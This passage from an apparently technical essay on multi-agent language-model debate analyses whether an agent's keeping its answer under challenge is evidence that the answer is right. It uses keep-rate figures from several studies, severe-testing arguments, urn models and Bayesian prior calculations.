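| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| The answer and generic text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% |

Empty padding made the peer more convincing to GPT-4o and less convincing to DeepSeek. The plausible wrong argument was the most convincing to both models. A stronger challenger therefore lowers both a, the chance that a model keeps a right answer, and b, the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Keeping an answer becomes better evidence that it is right only if b falls by a larger proportion than a.

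### Severe tests and open challenge

In *How My Book Begins* (2019), an extract from a 2018 book on statistics, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo sets out a minimal requirement for evidence. If a method was practically guaranteed to agree with a claim, and had little or no ability to find flaws in it, the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". Mayo (2024) adds that there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if, and only if, it was.

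For a debate, the chance that a challenge exposes a wrong answer is 1 − b. In the example, this is 70% when the challenger is right and 30% when the challenger is wrong, so a debate against a wrong challenger is a poor test by this standard. The words "just if it is" also require that right answers usually pass, which means a must be high. A model that drops nearly every answer when challenged doesn't meet this second requirement, because it gives up its right answers along with its wrong ones.

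Mayo illustrates the idea in *Severity* (2019) with three scales that all showed she had gained at least four pounds over a trip. The readings were convincing because every scale had also registered the extra three pounds when she weighed herself holding three one-pound books. The designer of a debate system can do a similar check by running the system on questions with known answers and counting how often the challenges get a model to give up a wrong answer.

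Mayo distinguishes severity from probability. An answer that was unlikely from the start can pass a demanding challenge and still probably be wrong, just as someone who tests positive for a rare disease may still be unlikely to have it. The severity requirement helps us decide whether a challenge was a real test, but to choose which answer to return, we also need the prior odds.

John Stuart Mill made a related case for free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that our best-supported beliefs have nothing to rest on except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody manages it, we are still far from certain, but we have done all we can to find the truth. This argument depends on having a wide range of critics. Six copies of one model provide a very narrow range, and they may all lack the argument that would expose the error.

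Mill also denied that truth always survives persecution. He argued that enough legal or social penalties will usually stop the spread of truth and error alike. Such penalties make a and b nearly equal, so a belief's survival is little evidence of whether it is true. The closest parallel in a debate is a challenger that wins by sounding confident or having more agents on its side, rather than by finding a mistake.

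### The effect of asking twice

An a/b ratio well above 1 does not show that the challenges had any effect. Suppose an agent ignores its peers and answers afresh each time, giving the right answer with probability 0.6 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.1. It will repeat a right first answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so the ratio is 6. Seeing the agent keep its answer once raises the probability that the answer is right from 60% to 90%, even though the agent ignored its rival's reasoning.

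When an agent keeps its answer here, that is evidence of which answer the agent favours. If the favourite is wrong, the evidence supports a wrong answer. For example, if the agent gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.1, keeping the answer favours the wrong one by 6 to 1.

A whole set of questions mixes the two cases. If the agent's favourite answer is right on half of the questions and wrong on the other half, a is 0.53, b is 0.33 and the ratio a/b is 1.6. The ratio falls to exactly 1 when the favourite is right on only one question in five. So when a model is asked twice, keeping its answer can look like a good signal on questions it usually gets right and a useless one on questions it usually gets wrong.

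Real agents usually see their previous answer, so they do not answer afresh. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models become more confident in an answer because they chose it, and resist changing it. It also found that the same models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. The first tendency raises both keep-rates. Suppose the imaginary agent, with the right answer as its favourite, repeats its previous answer half the time and answers afresh otherwise. Then a is 0.8 and b is 0.55, close to the figures in the opening example, even though peers have no influence on it.

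Hao and colleagues measured this effect in a condition without peer messages, where they gave each GPT-4o agent its own previous answer and asked it to reconsider. The agents changed their answers 37% of the time. They kept 1,466 of 1,918 right answers (76%) and 1,811 of 3,282 wrong ones (55%), so reconsidering alone gave a ratio of about 1.39 between the two rates.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the wording:

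- On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.
- On MMLU-Pro questions where the copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.
- Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 48%, when it could also see what its peers had answered.

A test of debate outcomes needs a control in which agents receive the same prompt without their peers' messages, because agents sometimes change their answers just from being asked again. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran such a control alongside every debate, with the same questions and number of rounds. They also made agents answer immediately after reading a round's message, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answers, this forced answer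 already matched the new one 65% of the time in debates but only 22% of the time in the control. Peers' messages therefore cause some changes beyond those caused by asking again.

Among agents that kept their answers, the forced answer matched the final one 97–99% of the time in both conditions. An agent that writes a long defence of its answer has usually settled on that answer before it starts writing. It may have weighed the rival's argument while reading it, but the defence is not good evidence that it did.

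Jiang and colleagues report no control of this kind, but they did check that survival rates track correctness. On IMO-AnswerBench problems where only one of the six copies began with the right answer, the copy with the highest survival rate was right 47–49% of the time. A random pick would be right 17% of the time, and the best prior signal did 15 to 22 percentage points worse than the survival rate. These cases are the best hint that the challenges add something, since an answer that only one copy in six gives is often not the one the model gives most often. But wrong answers to mathematics problems can be scattered, with five wrong copies giving five different numbers, and then the right answer may be the model's most common one even if it appears only once. Asking again without any peers would show how much of the result remains without the challenges.

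The control, in which agents reconsider alone, may give nearly the same evidence as debate with fewer tokens, because the agents don't read each other's work. In the main test by Hao and colleagues, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after a full exchange of reasoning, but the exchange used 57% more tokens.

### A model of debate with no average gain

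*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a mathematical model of debate that seems at first to rule out learning anything from it. The model represents each agent by a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random probabilities that add up to 1, and then draws an answer from those probabilities. On average, the agent's chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight.

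After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for each visible agent, including itself, that gave that answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares this to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball leads to adding another of the same colour.

Suppose three identical agents each have an urn with ten balls, six of them for the right answer, so each agent's belief in that answer is 60%. All three answer, and each adds three balls to its urn. Their belief afterwards depends on how many of the agents were right.

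| Right answers in the round | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 62% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 54% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 60%. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if that belief equals the average belief of the agents it can see. This holds for identical agents that all see one another, and for an agent that sees only its own last answer, as when it is asked twice.

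*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this result alongside a theory that seems to contradict it, in which a right answer among the responses makes the next round more accurate than it would have been without one. The urn model shows how both can be true. Belief in the right answer rises after rounds with several right answers and falls after rounds with none, and these changes average out to zero.

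Choi and colleagues take the theorem to mean that voting produces essentially all of the accuracy gain from a debate. The theorem predicts that agents' average accuracy stays flat from round to round, and their measurements fit this only roughly. When five copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated for five rounds, their average accuracy stayed at about 80% on medical questions but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63% to 70% between the first round and the second.

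The theorem does not directly cover SVR-MAD either, because SVR-MAD picks challengers that disagree. On a yes-or-no question, a disagreeing pair always has one right answer and one wrong one. Adding a ball for each would change the fraction in the urn above from 6/10 to 7/12, or 58%, so the average would not stay the same.

### What an observer can still learn

A flat average says nothing about whether individual outcomes are informative. Take 100 agents, half of them right, with keep-rates of 0.8 and 0.5.

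| Opening answer | Kept it | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (50 agents) | 40 | – | 10 |
| Wrong (50 agents) | 25 | 10 | 15 |

Ten agents switch from the right answer to a wrong one and ten others do the reverse, so accuracy is 50% before and after the debate. But 40 of the 65 retained answers are right (62%), compared with 10 of the 35 abandoned ones (29%). Someone who watched the debate could therefore choose between agents by checking which ones kept their answers.

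The same thing happens in the urn model. Suppose an agent that sees only its own answers starts with six balls for the right answer and one for each of four wrong ones. After giving the right answer, it has seven balls out of eleven for that answer, so it repeats it 64% of the time. After giving a wrong one, it has two out of eleven for that answer and repeats it 18% of the time. The agent's expected belief in the right answer stays at 60%, but an observer who sees it keep its answer can multiply the odds that the answer is right by 3.5. The observer cannot see into the urn, so the repetition is evidence about which answer has the most balls.

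That clue is again the agent's favourite answer, and it helps only if favourites tend to be right. In this model, a peer's answer adds one ball regardless of the quality of the argument behind it. SVR-MAD relies on agents telling good arguments from bad ones, an ability this model leaves out.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add the missing part. In their version, each agent also adds some weight based on its own critique of what it has read. If the critique gives the right answer more than its current share, the agent's expected belief rises by

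δ/(S + C),

where δ is the extra weight for the right answer, S is the agent's total weight before the round, and C is all the weight added during it. In the example with three agents, suppose the critique adds two balls and puts 1.5 of them, on average, on the right answer. Its current share would be 1.2, so δ is 0.3, and the expected belief rises by 0.3/(10 + 5), from 60% to 62%. A critique that favoured the wrong answers would make δ negative and lower the belief by the same formula.

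## How often right and wrong answers survive a challenge

An agent keeping its answer after a challenge is evidence for that answer only if agents keep right answers more often than wrong ones (a > b). Few studies report these two rates, but several publish enough counts to calculate them. The results mostly show that agents do keep right answers more often, though the gap is often small and sometimes reverses.

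### People who hold out against a group

The idea of trusting whoever resists persuasion is older than debate between language models. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, tried it on data from 144 people who had estimated six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. For four of the quantities, people then saw either every estimate in their group of twelve or only the average, and estimated again. For the other two, they estimated again without new information, and the overall distribution of estimates barely changed.

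Madirolas and de Polavieja measured how far each person moved towards the group:

w = (log x₂ − log x₁)/(log xₛ − log x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are the person's first and second estimates and xₛ is the group's average. Someone who starts at 800 km, sees a group average of 200 km and moves to 400 km has gone halfway on a logarithmic scale, so w is 0.5. People who keep their estimate have a w of 0. The value that best fitted the whole data set was 0.53, but individuals varied a great deal, with one cluster near 0 and another near 1.

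They then averaged the first estimates of only the people with a low w, the resisters. The border is 734 km long. The whole crowd's average was 302 km, and the resisters' average was 714 km. Two variants of the calculation gave 689 km and 780 km. A method based on clustering gave between 422 and 512 km, well short of the true length but closer than the crowd's average. Weighting people by their stated confidence did not improve the group's estimates.

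The border question suits the method because most people were badly wrong in the same direction. The calculation also used only cut-offs for w at which the resisters' answers differed significantly from the crowd's. This moves the final answer away from the crowd's, which helps when the crowd is far from the truth but could hurt when it is close.

It is also unclear how much sticking with an answer depends on the person. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, had 216 students answer 36 estimation questions before and after seeing other people's estimates. Some students kept their first estimate much more often than others, but a simulation in which everyone had the same chance of doing so produced a fairly similar spread. Someone who keeps their estimate on one question may therefore be no more likely than others to do so on another.

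### People who read a debate

A choice between a true and a false statement gives a clean a and b, unlike an estimate of a length, which is closer to or further from the truth rather than simply right or wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, a separate copy of the model argued for each statement. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for either the true or the false statement, and the participant could ask it questions.

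Some participants also discussed the question after reading the debate, either with other people or with two language models, and then chose a third time. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| What people had just done | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate (first group) | 34 of 38 (89%) | 35 of 54 (65%) | 1.38 |
| Read a debate (second group) | 59 of 66 (89%) | 40 of 61 (66%) | 1.36 |
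| Read a debate (third group) | 39 of 53 (74%) | 34 of 52 (65%) | 1.13 |
| Heard a single advocate | 23 of 41 (56%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 0.95 |
| Discussed it with other people (second group) | 73 of 80 (91%) | 41 of 47 (87%) | 1.05 |
| Discussed it with two models (third group) | 51 of 57 (89%) | 39 of 48 (81%) | 1.10 |

Across the three groups that read a debate, people kept 84% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. A gap that large among 324 people is very unlikely to be chance, but keeping an answer is only modest evidence that it is right. If an answer starts with a 50% chance of being right, that probability rises to 56% when the person keeps it and falls to 31% when they change it.

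The single advocate changed many more minds, but about equally toward right and wrong answers, so whether a person kept an answer was almost no help in judging whether it was right. People's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

These formats differ somewhat from a challenge in SVR-MAD. In a debate, someone always defends the reader's answer, whereas a challenged agent has to defend its answer itself. The single advocate sometimes agreed with the person from the start. In the discussions, some people will have met nobody who disagreed with them, which raises both keep-rates and pushes their ratio towards 1.

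### Models that read the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models. Accuracy rose significantly for only one of the five commercial models when they answered without further instructions. The keep-rates were more favourable.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 of 168 (99%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 184 of 184 (100%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
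| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 169 of 180 (94%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| GPT-4o | 160 of 171 (94%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 145 of 162 (90%) | 23 of 28 (82%) |

All five models kept right answers more often than wrong ones. Each row includes few wrong answers, and it covers only about 100 different questions because each debate appears twice, with the arguments in opposite orders. Together, the models kept 95% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. At those rates, the odds that the original answer is right are multiplied by 1.5 when a model keeps it and by 0.13 when a model revises it, so one revision would cancel about five retentions.

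Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, even though it too kept right answers more often than wrong ones. Because it began with 162 right answers and only 28 wrong ones, it gave up more right answers (17) than it corrected wrong ones (5). A debate can therefore make a model less accurate even when the answers it keeps are slightly more likely to be right than the ones it abandons.

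The results change when the models start with a false belief. In another condition, Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold either a true general view of the topic or a false one, such as that nobody has managed to build a supersonic aircraft. With a true view, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 96% of its right answers and 29% of its wrong ones. With a false view, it kept 3 of 26 right answers (12%) and 159 of 172 wrong ones (92%). GPT-5.2 was similar with a false view, keeping 5 of 33 right answers and 159 of 165 wrong ones.

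Here, when a model keeps its answer, that mostly shows which way it already leaned. The models were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view, which exaggerates the effect, though they were also instructed to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. But a model can also pick up a false belief in training, and the same problem would then affect every question that depends on that belief.

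When a smaller model decides between two answers, which one survives depends heavily on the order of the arguments in the prompt. After a debate, Llama-3.1-8B chose the true statement 83% of the time if the argument for it came first and 42% of the time if it came second.

### Outnumbered agents

Some of the models read a debate and then discussed the question in panels of three or seven, a setup closer to ordinary multi-agent debate. Carro and colleagues gave some panel members a true view and others a false one, then looked at the members whose answer was in the minority.

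| Panel | Gave up a right minority answer | Gave up a wrong minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three members, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven members, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies of one model, outnumbered agents with right answers gave in more often than those with wrong answers. For survival to be evidence that an answer is right, the opposite must hold. The gap in the three-member panels could be chance, but the difference between same-model and mixed panels of seven is much too large for that. It is harder to tell why mixing helped, because members of the mixed panels also had different personas, with traits such as religion and political affiliation.

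This result is a potential problem for SVR-MAD, whose tests all used copies of one model. One important difference between the set-ups is that SVR-MAD shows a receiver one opponent at a time, which hides how badly outnumbered the receiver is.

### Survival rates on easy and hard questions

Jiang and colleagues tested survival rates most directly, by checking how often the agent with the best score was right. They sorted the IMO-AnswerBench problems by how many of the six copies had the right answer before the debate.

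On problems that at least four copies got right, the copy ranked first by a prior signal (token likelihood, perplexity or stated confidence) was right 67–87% of the time. On problems that only one copy got right, this fell to 5–34%, and the worst signal did worse than picking a copy at random.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence. On problems beyond a model's ability, copies with wrong answers can be highly confident while the copy with the right answer is less so. The sorting probably contributes too, because if five of six copies get a problem wrong, the model is likely to give the right answer a low token likelihood.

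Survival rates fell too, but not as far.

| Copies with the right answer | Random pick is right | Top copy by survival rate is right | Lead over the best prior signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 33% | 68–78% | 18–23 points |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 47–49% | 15–22 points |

Choosing by survival rate multiplied the odds of finding a right copy by between four and seven, compared with a random pick. This increase reflects several challenges and a choice of the best of six agents, so it is not an estimate of a/b for one challenge. It does imply that a was larger than b on these problems, though part of the gap may come from reconsidering rather than from the challenges.

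The advantage was much smaller in the complete method. On problems where one to three copies were right, SVR-MAD matched or beat every rival debate method in three of the four settings, and in the fourth it answered one fewer question correctly than S²-MAD. SVR-MAD's strict acceptance rule stops at the first agent that passes, so the debate often ends before it is clear which agent would have had the best record. On the hardest problem groups, a method that picks the top survivor would still be wrong about half the time.

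### Groups that end in agreement

Another set of figures appears at first to give much stronger support. In *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed SAUCE, a method for judging how far to trust a debate's result. They took 12,032 debates on MMLU-Pro among three copies of Qwen3-4B, selected the 10,696 that ended in unanimous agreement, and counted how many times any agent had changed its answer during the debate.

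| Changes of answer | Debates | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,004 | 76.9% |
| One | 1,595 | 49.5% |
| Two | 486 | 44.4% |
| Three or more | 611 | 38.8% |

The 76.9% in the first row is the accuracy of a model's answer when three copies of it agree from the outset. In those 8,004 debates, the agents ended in agreement and none of them changed its answer, so they must also have begun in agreement. No answer was challenged, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of answers that survived debate.

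The second row does contain challenges. Each of these debates had one change and ended unanimously, so the group must have started two against one, with the dissenter later joining the pair. The pair's answer was right only half the time, which is low for an answer that two members kept and the third adopted. Still, a and b can't be calculated from this row, because it leaves out every debate in which the dissenter held firm or won the others over.

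Zhang and colleagues present the table as descriptive and do not claim that changing answers causes errors. The table mainly shows that disagreement is a sign that a question is difficult. Once a group has disagreed, accuracy falls much less with further answer changes than with the first.

### Peer influence beyond reconsidering

We can use the experiment by Hao and colleagues to separate the effect of peers from the effect of being asked again. When GPT-4o agents reconsidered alone, the ratio of the rate at which they kept right answers to the rate at which they kept wrong ones was already 1.39.

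Those agents had stood by 1,466 right answers and 1,811 wrong ones when alone. In a separate run from the same starting point, they saw their peers' answers without any reasoning. They switched to a peer's answer in 295 of the right cases and 665 of the wrong ones. They therefore resisted their peers in 80% of the right cases and 63% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.26. Across both runs, agents were 1.75 times as likely to keep an answer when alone and then resist their peers if the answer was right than if it was wrong.

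The changes were less encouraging when agents could also read their peers' reasoning. Another 487 agents, who had kept their answers in both earlier conditions, now switched to a peer's answer. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. The first two groups nearly cancel out, with a net loss of 20 right answers.

Even if revisions improve and worsen answers equally often, a and b can differ, because some revisions replace one wrong answer with another. The agents abandoned 321 wrong answers and 166 right ones, from two pools of nearly the same size. They kept roughly 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. So although these switches barely changed accuracy, an observer could still have learned something from which agents changed their answers. Across all the agents, accuracy was slightly higher when they saw their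 peers' reasoning (45.9%) than when they saw only their peers' answers (44.5%).

Agents also had some ability to recognise a peer's right answer. Hao and colleagues compared agents that started out right with agents that started out wrong but had at least one right peer, adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's opening answer. When agents could read their peers' reasoning, 40% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer and 32% of the right agents switched to a wrong one.

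The number of peers on each side mattered far more than this. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues chose the answers that an agent's four peers gave. The agents were right 14% of the time with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. Keeping an answer is a much easier test for an agent whose peers support it than for one that stands alone.

Compared with reconsidering alone, a full exchange of reasoning turned 107 wrong majority answers right and 107 right ones wrong, so discussion produced no net gain in the group's final answers. Reconsidering alone had produced a net gain, correcting 130 majority answers and making 75 wrong.

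Other models benefit more from seeing their peers' responses. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) compared debate with private revision, in which each agent got the debate prompt but saw only its own previous response. Across twelve settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than debate. Much of the gap came from ties, which debate tends to break. When Li and colleagues gave tied votes the credit a random choice would earn, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate.

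### Collapses and corrections

Li and colleagues mainly studied how debate affects majorities. They call it a collapse when a majority that starts out right ends up wrong, and a correction when one that starts out wrong ends up right. In 6,925 debates among three copies of a model on MMLU-Pro, they found 253 collapses. Of these, 149 began in the first round. The other 104, about two in five, began later, after the right answer had survived at least one round.

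One way to prevent collapses is to ignore the discussion and always return the opening majority's answer. Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 of the debates this way. It would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. This would be worthwhile only if a collapse were at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

Raw counts like these depend on how many majorities were right to begin with. In 200 debates among copies of GLM-4.6, 6 of 152 right majorities collapsed (4%) and 5 of 48 wrong ones recovered (10%). Accuracy slipped from 76% to 75.5%, although a wrong majority was more than twice as likely to fall. The same comparison is possible for several models that reason at length before answering:

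| Model | Right majorities that collapsed | Wrong majorities corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18 of 656 (2.7%) | 16 of 317 (5.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 of 716 (2.1%) | 17 of 264 (6.4%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 of 737 (3.3%) | 17 of 241 (7.1%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 of 754 (1.2%) | 7 of 212 (3.3%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43 of 1,384 (3.1%) | 78 of 488 (16.0%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 33 of 1,491 (2.2%) | 49 of 402 (12.2%) |
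| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87 of 472 (18.4%) | 42 of 344 (12.2%) |

Wrong majorities were overturned more often than right ones in every model except the last, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That model showed the same pattern on hard problems from the MATH collection, where it lost 7% of right majorities and corrected 28% of wrong ones. So whether a exceeds b can depend on the questions as well as the model.

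These figures probably overstate how well debate separates right answers from wrong ones. Many opening majorities are unanimous, and as in the SAUCE table, nobody in a unanimous group challenges the answer. Right majorities are likely to be unanimous more often than wrong ones, so they may survive more often partly because they face less opposition. The figures also don't include changes from one wrong majority answer to another, which SVR-MAD would count as revisions.

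In a separate set of 1,255 debates, the majority changed from right to wrong (a collapse) more often than from wrong to right (a correction). Restoring the opening majority whenever the first round overturned it would have prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. All 74 collapses came from four of the model runs. In those runs, an answer overturned in the first round was more likely to be right than the answer that replaced it.

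### Where the premise holds

Debate outcomes most clearly fail to show which answer to trust when models share an error. In one test that gave teams the same misleading evidence, wrong team answers survived in 221 of 232 cases and right ones in only 177. Shared bad evidence makes the wrong answer easy to defend and the right one look like a mistake. Models given a false belief in their instructions behaved the same way.

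Right answers survived more often than wrong ones when the receivers were capable models without such a belief, and when people could read arguments for both sides. The same was true for most models in the majority counts and for GPT-4o agents facing their peers. The GPT-4o difference arose partly because those agents were already more likely to repeat a right answer than a wrong one when nobody challenged it. The ratio a/b in these cases was usually between 1.1 and 1.8, so seeing a model keep its answer once should change an estimate only a little.

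The assumption that right answers survive challenges more often than wrong ones is unreliable when a receiver hears only one persuasive advocate, when a small model favours whichever argument comes first, or when a single correct agent faces several copies of itself that share a mistake. Survival rates alone don't show which of these situations applies, because an agent defending a shared error can keep its answer through every challenge, just as an agent defending the truth can.

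## Combining a prior estimate with a few debate outcomes

SVR-MAD accepts an answer after only two or three retentions, and one retention usually multiplies the odds that an answer is right by less than 2. This is little evidence, so an agent's starting estimate should still matter a lot. But the posterior-dominant rule drops that estimate after the first challenge. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much evidence a few challenges provide and how good the starting estimate was.

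### What a few challenges reveal about an agent

Let θ be the probability that an agent keeps its answer when challenged. Nobody knows θ exactly, but a Beta distribution can describe a guess about it. This is a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, in which the height of the curve at θ is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

The parameters α and β set the shape. When both are 1, the curve is flat and every value of θ is equally plausible.

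Each challenge is a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes. The probability of seeing r retentions and c revisions is proportional to θ^r × (1 − θ)^c. Multiplying this by the curve above gives another Beta distribution, with parameters α + r and β + c, so updating the guess only requires adding the new counts. The mean of the updated distribution is

(α + r)/(α + β + D),

where D is the number of challenges. The parameters α and β therefore act like retentions and revisions from imaginary earlier challenges. Their sum is the prior strength. With a prior strength of 2, the prior and the data have equal weight after two real challenges, and the prior's share falls to 10% only after eighteen.

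If the prior strength is zero, the mean is r/D. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the survival rate, 2r/D − 1. The survival rate is therefore the Beta–Bernoulli estimate with no prior, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The same rescaling with a flat prior gives (r − c)/(D + 2). The larger denominator separates short records from long ones. For example, an agent that survives two challenges out of two scores 0.5, and one that survives five out of five scores 0.71.

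The table shows what different records imply under a flat prior. There is a 95% probability that θ is above the lower bound.

| Challenges survived | Survival rate | Mean of θ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Two or three retained answers are very weak evidence. An agent that keeps only half its answers would still keep three out of three one time in eight. The survival rate ranks an agent with two out of two above one with nine out of ten, but both the mean and the lower bound reverse that order. The mean and the lower bound can also rank agents differently. Two out of two has a slightly higher mean than four out of five but a worse lower bound.

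People make a similar mistake when they judge evidence. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) describes Griffin and Tversky's 1992 explanation of over- and underconfidence, which is that people pay too much attention to how extreme the evidence is and too little to how reliable it is. A survival rate of 1 from two challenges is as extreme as possible but not very reliable.

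After a single retention, an estimate with a prior strength of zero predicts that the agent will always keep its answer. Leaving out the prior is therefore less cautious than it may look, even though it adds no assumptions. The blog post *Bayes: radical, liberal, or conservative?* argues more generally that weak priors "are not necessarily conservative at all" when the aim is prediction.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a general rule for choosing priors that gives an alternative default to the flat prior, with α and β both set to one half. After two retentions, this raises the mean of θ from 0.75 to 0.83 and the lower bound from 0.37 to 0.43. After three, it raises the lower bound from 0.47 to 0.56. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) reports that Jeffreys came to see such priors as conventions, like units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman conclude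 that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small, which applies to a sample of only two or three challenges.

Default priors can also make weak evidence look strong. The blog post *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities is that they tend to be too strong* (2015) discusses a study of whether attractive parents have a different ratio of sons to daughters. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about one time in five. Yet a flat prior gives a 90% probability that the true difference is in the observed direction, a figure the post's author does not believe. Similarly, in a debate, a flat prior on θ gives an 87.5% probability that θ is above one half after just two retentions.

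### From keeping answers to being right

The methods so far estimate an agent's tendency to keep its answers when challenged, not whether its current answer is right. Challenging a stubborn agent many times would only give a more precise estimate of how stubborn it is.

An answer's chance of surviving a challenge varies less than its chance of being right. Suppose again that agents keep right answers in 80% of challenges (a = 0.8) and wrong answers in 50% (b = 0.5). An answer with a 1/6 chance of being right will survive the next challenge 55% of the time, and one with a 5/6 chance will survive it 75% of the time. Although the second answer is five times as likely to be right, a few challenges will often produce the same record for both.

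To estimate the chance that an answer is right, the observed outcomes have to update the prior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (a/b)^r × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^c.

With these keep-rates, keeping an answer twice multiplies the odds by 1.6² = 2.56. The odds rise from 0.2 to 0.51 for a prior of 1/6, and from 5 to 12.8 for a prior of 5/6.

| Chance of being right before debate | After two retentions | After three retentions | Survival rate |
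|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (17%) | 34% | 45% | 1 |
| 5/6 (83%) | 93% | 95% | 1 |

The posterior-dominant rule gives both agents the same score. Under the strict acceptance rule with C set to 2, SVR-MAD would return either agent's answer after two retentions, although the first agent's answer is about twice as likely to be wrong as right.

The table treats each answer separately, as if the agents were working on different questions. If they give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, each agent's record is also evidence about the other's answer. If both agents then survive two challenges, their records cancel out, and the answer that started with a 5/6 chance of being right still has that chance, while the survival rates are both 1.

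Now suppose the agent with the stronger prior keeps its answer once and revises it once, while its rival survives both challenges. The survival rates are 0 and 1, so the rule picks the rival. Bayes' rule still slightly favours the first agent's original answer, at 56%. Multiplying the starting odds of 5 by 0.64 for its record and dividing by 2.56 for its rival's record gives odds of 1.25.

### How much evidence it takes to outweigh a prior

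Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that the data often control the posterior so completely that the details of the prior make no practical difference (quoted in Owhadi and Scovel, 2015, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*). Their account of when this holds, called stable estimation, requires the data to clearly favour some range of values, and the prior to be fairly even within that range and not strongly concentrated elsewhere.

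Two or three debate outcomes do not meet the first condition. In the example above, the prior odds of the two answers differ by a factor of 25. About seven retentions, each multiplying the odds by 1.6, would make up that difference. The answer that starts at 5/6 passes 95% after three retentions, while the one that starts at 1/6 needs ten. In a debate among six agents, a receiver has at most five rivals, so it would have to face some of them more than once to reach ten. Each repeated challenge from the same rival would add less new evidence.

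Owhadi and Scovel also quote the statistician A. W. F. Edwards's reply to the idea that the prior hardly matters: "The less said about this 'defence' the better." They study problems with a continuous range of possible answers, where a tiny change to the prior can determine whether the posterior ever settles on the truth. A choice between right and wrong is much simpler, but even then, if the prior gives the truth zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it.

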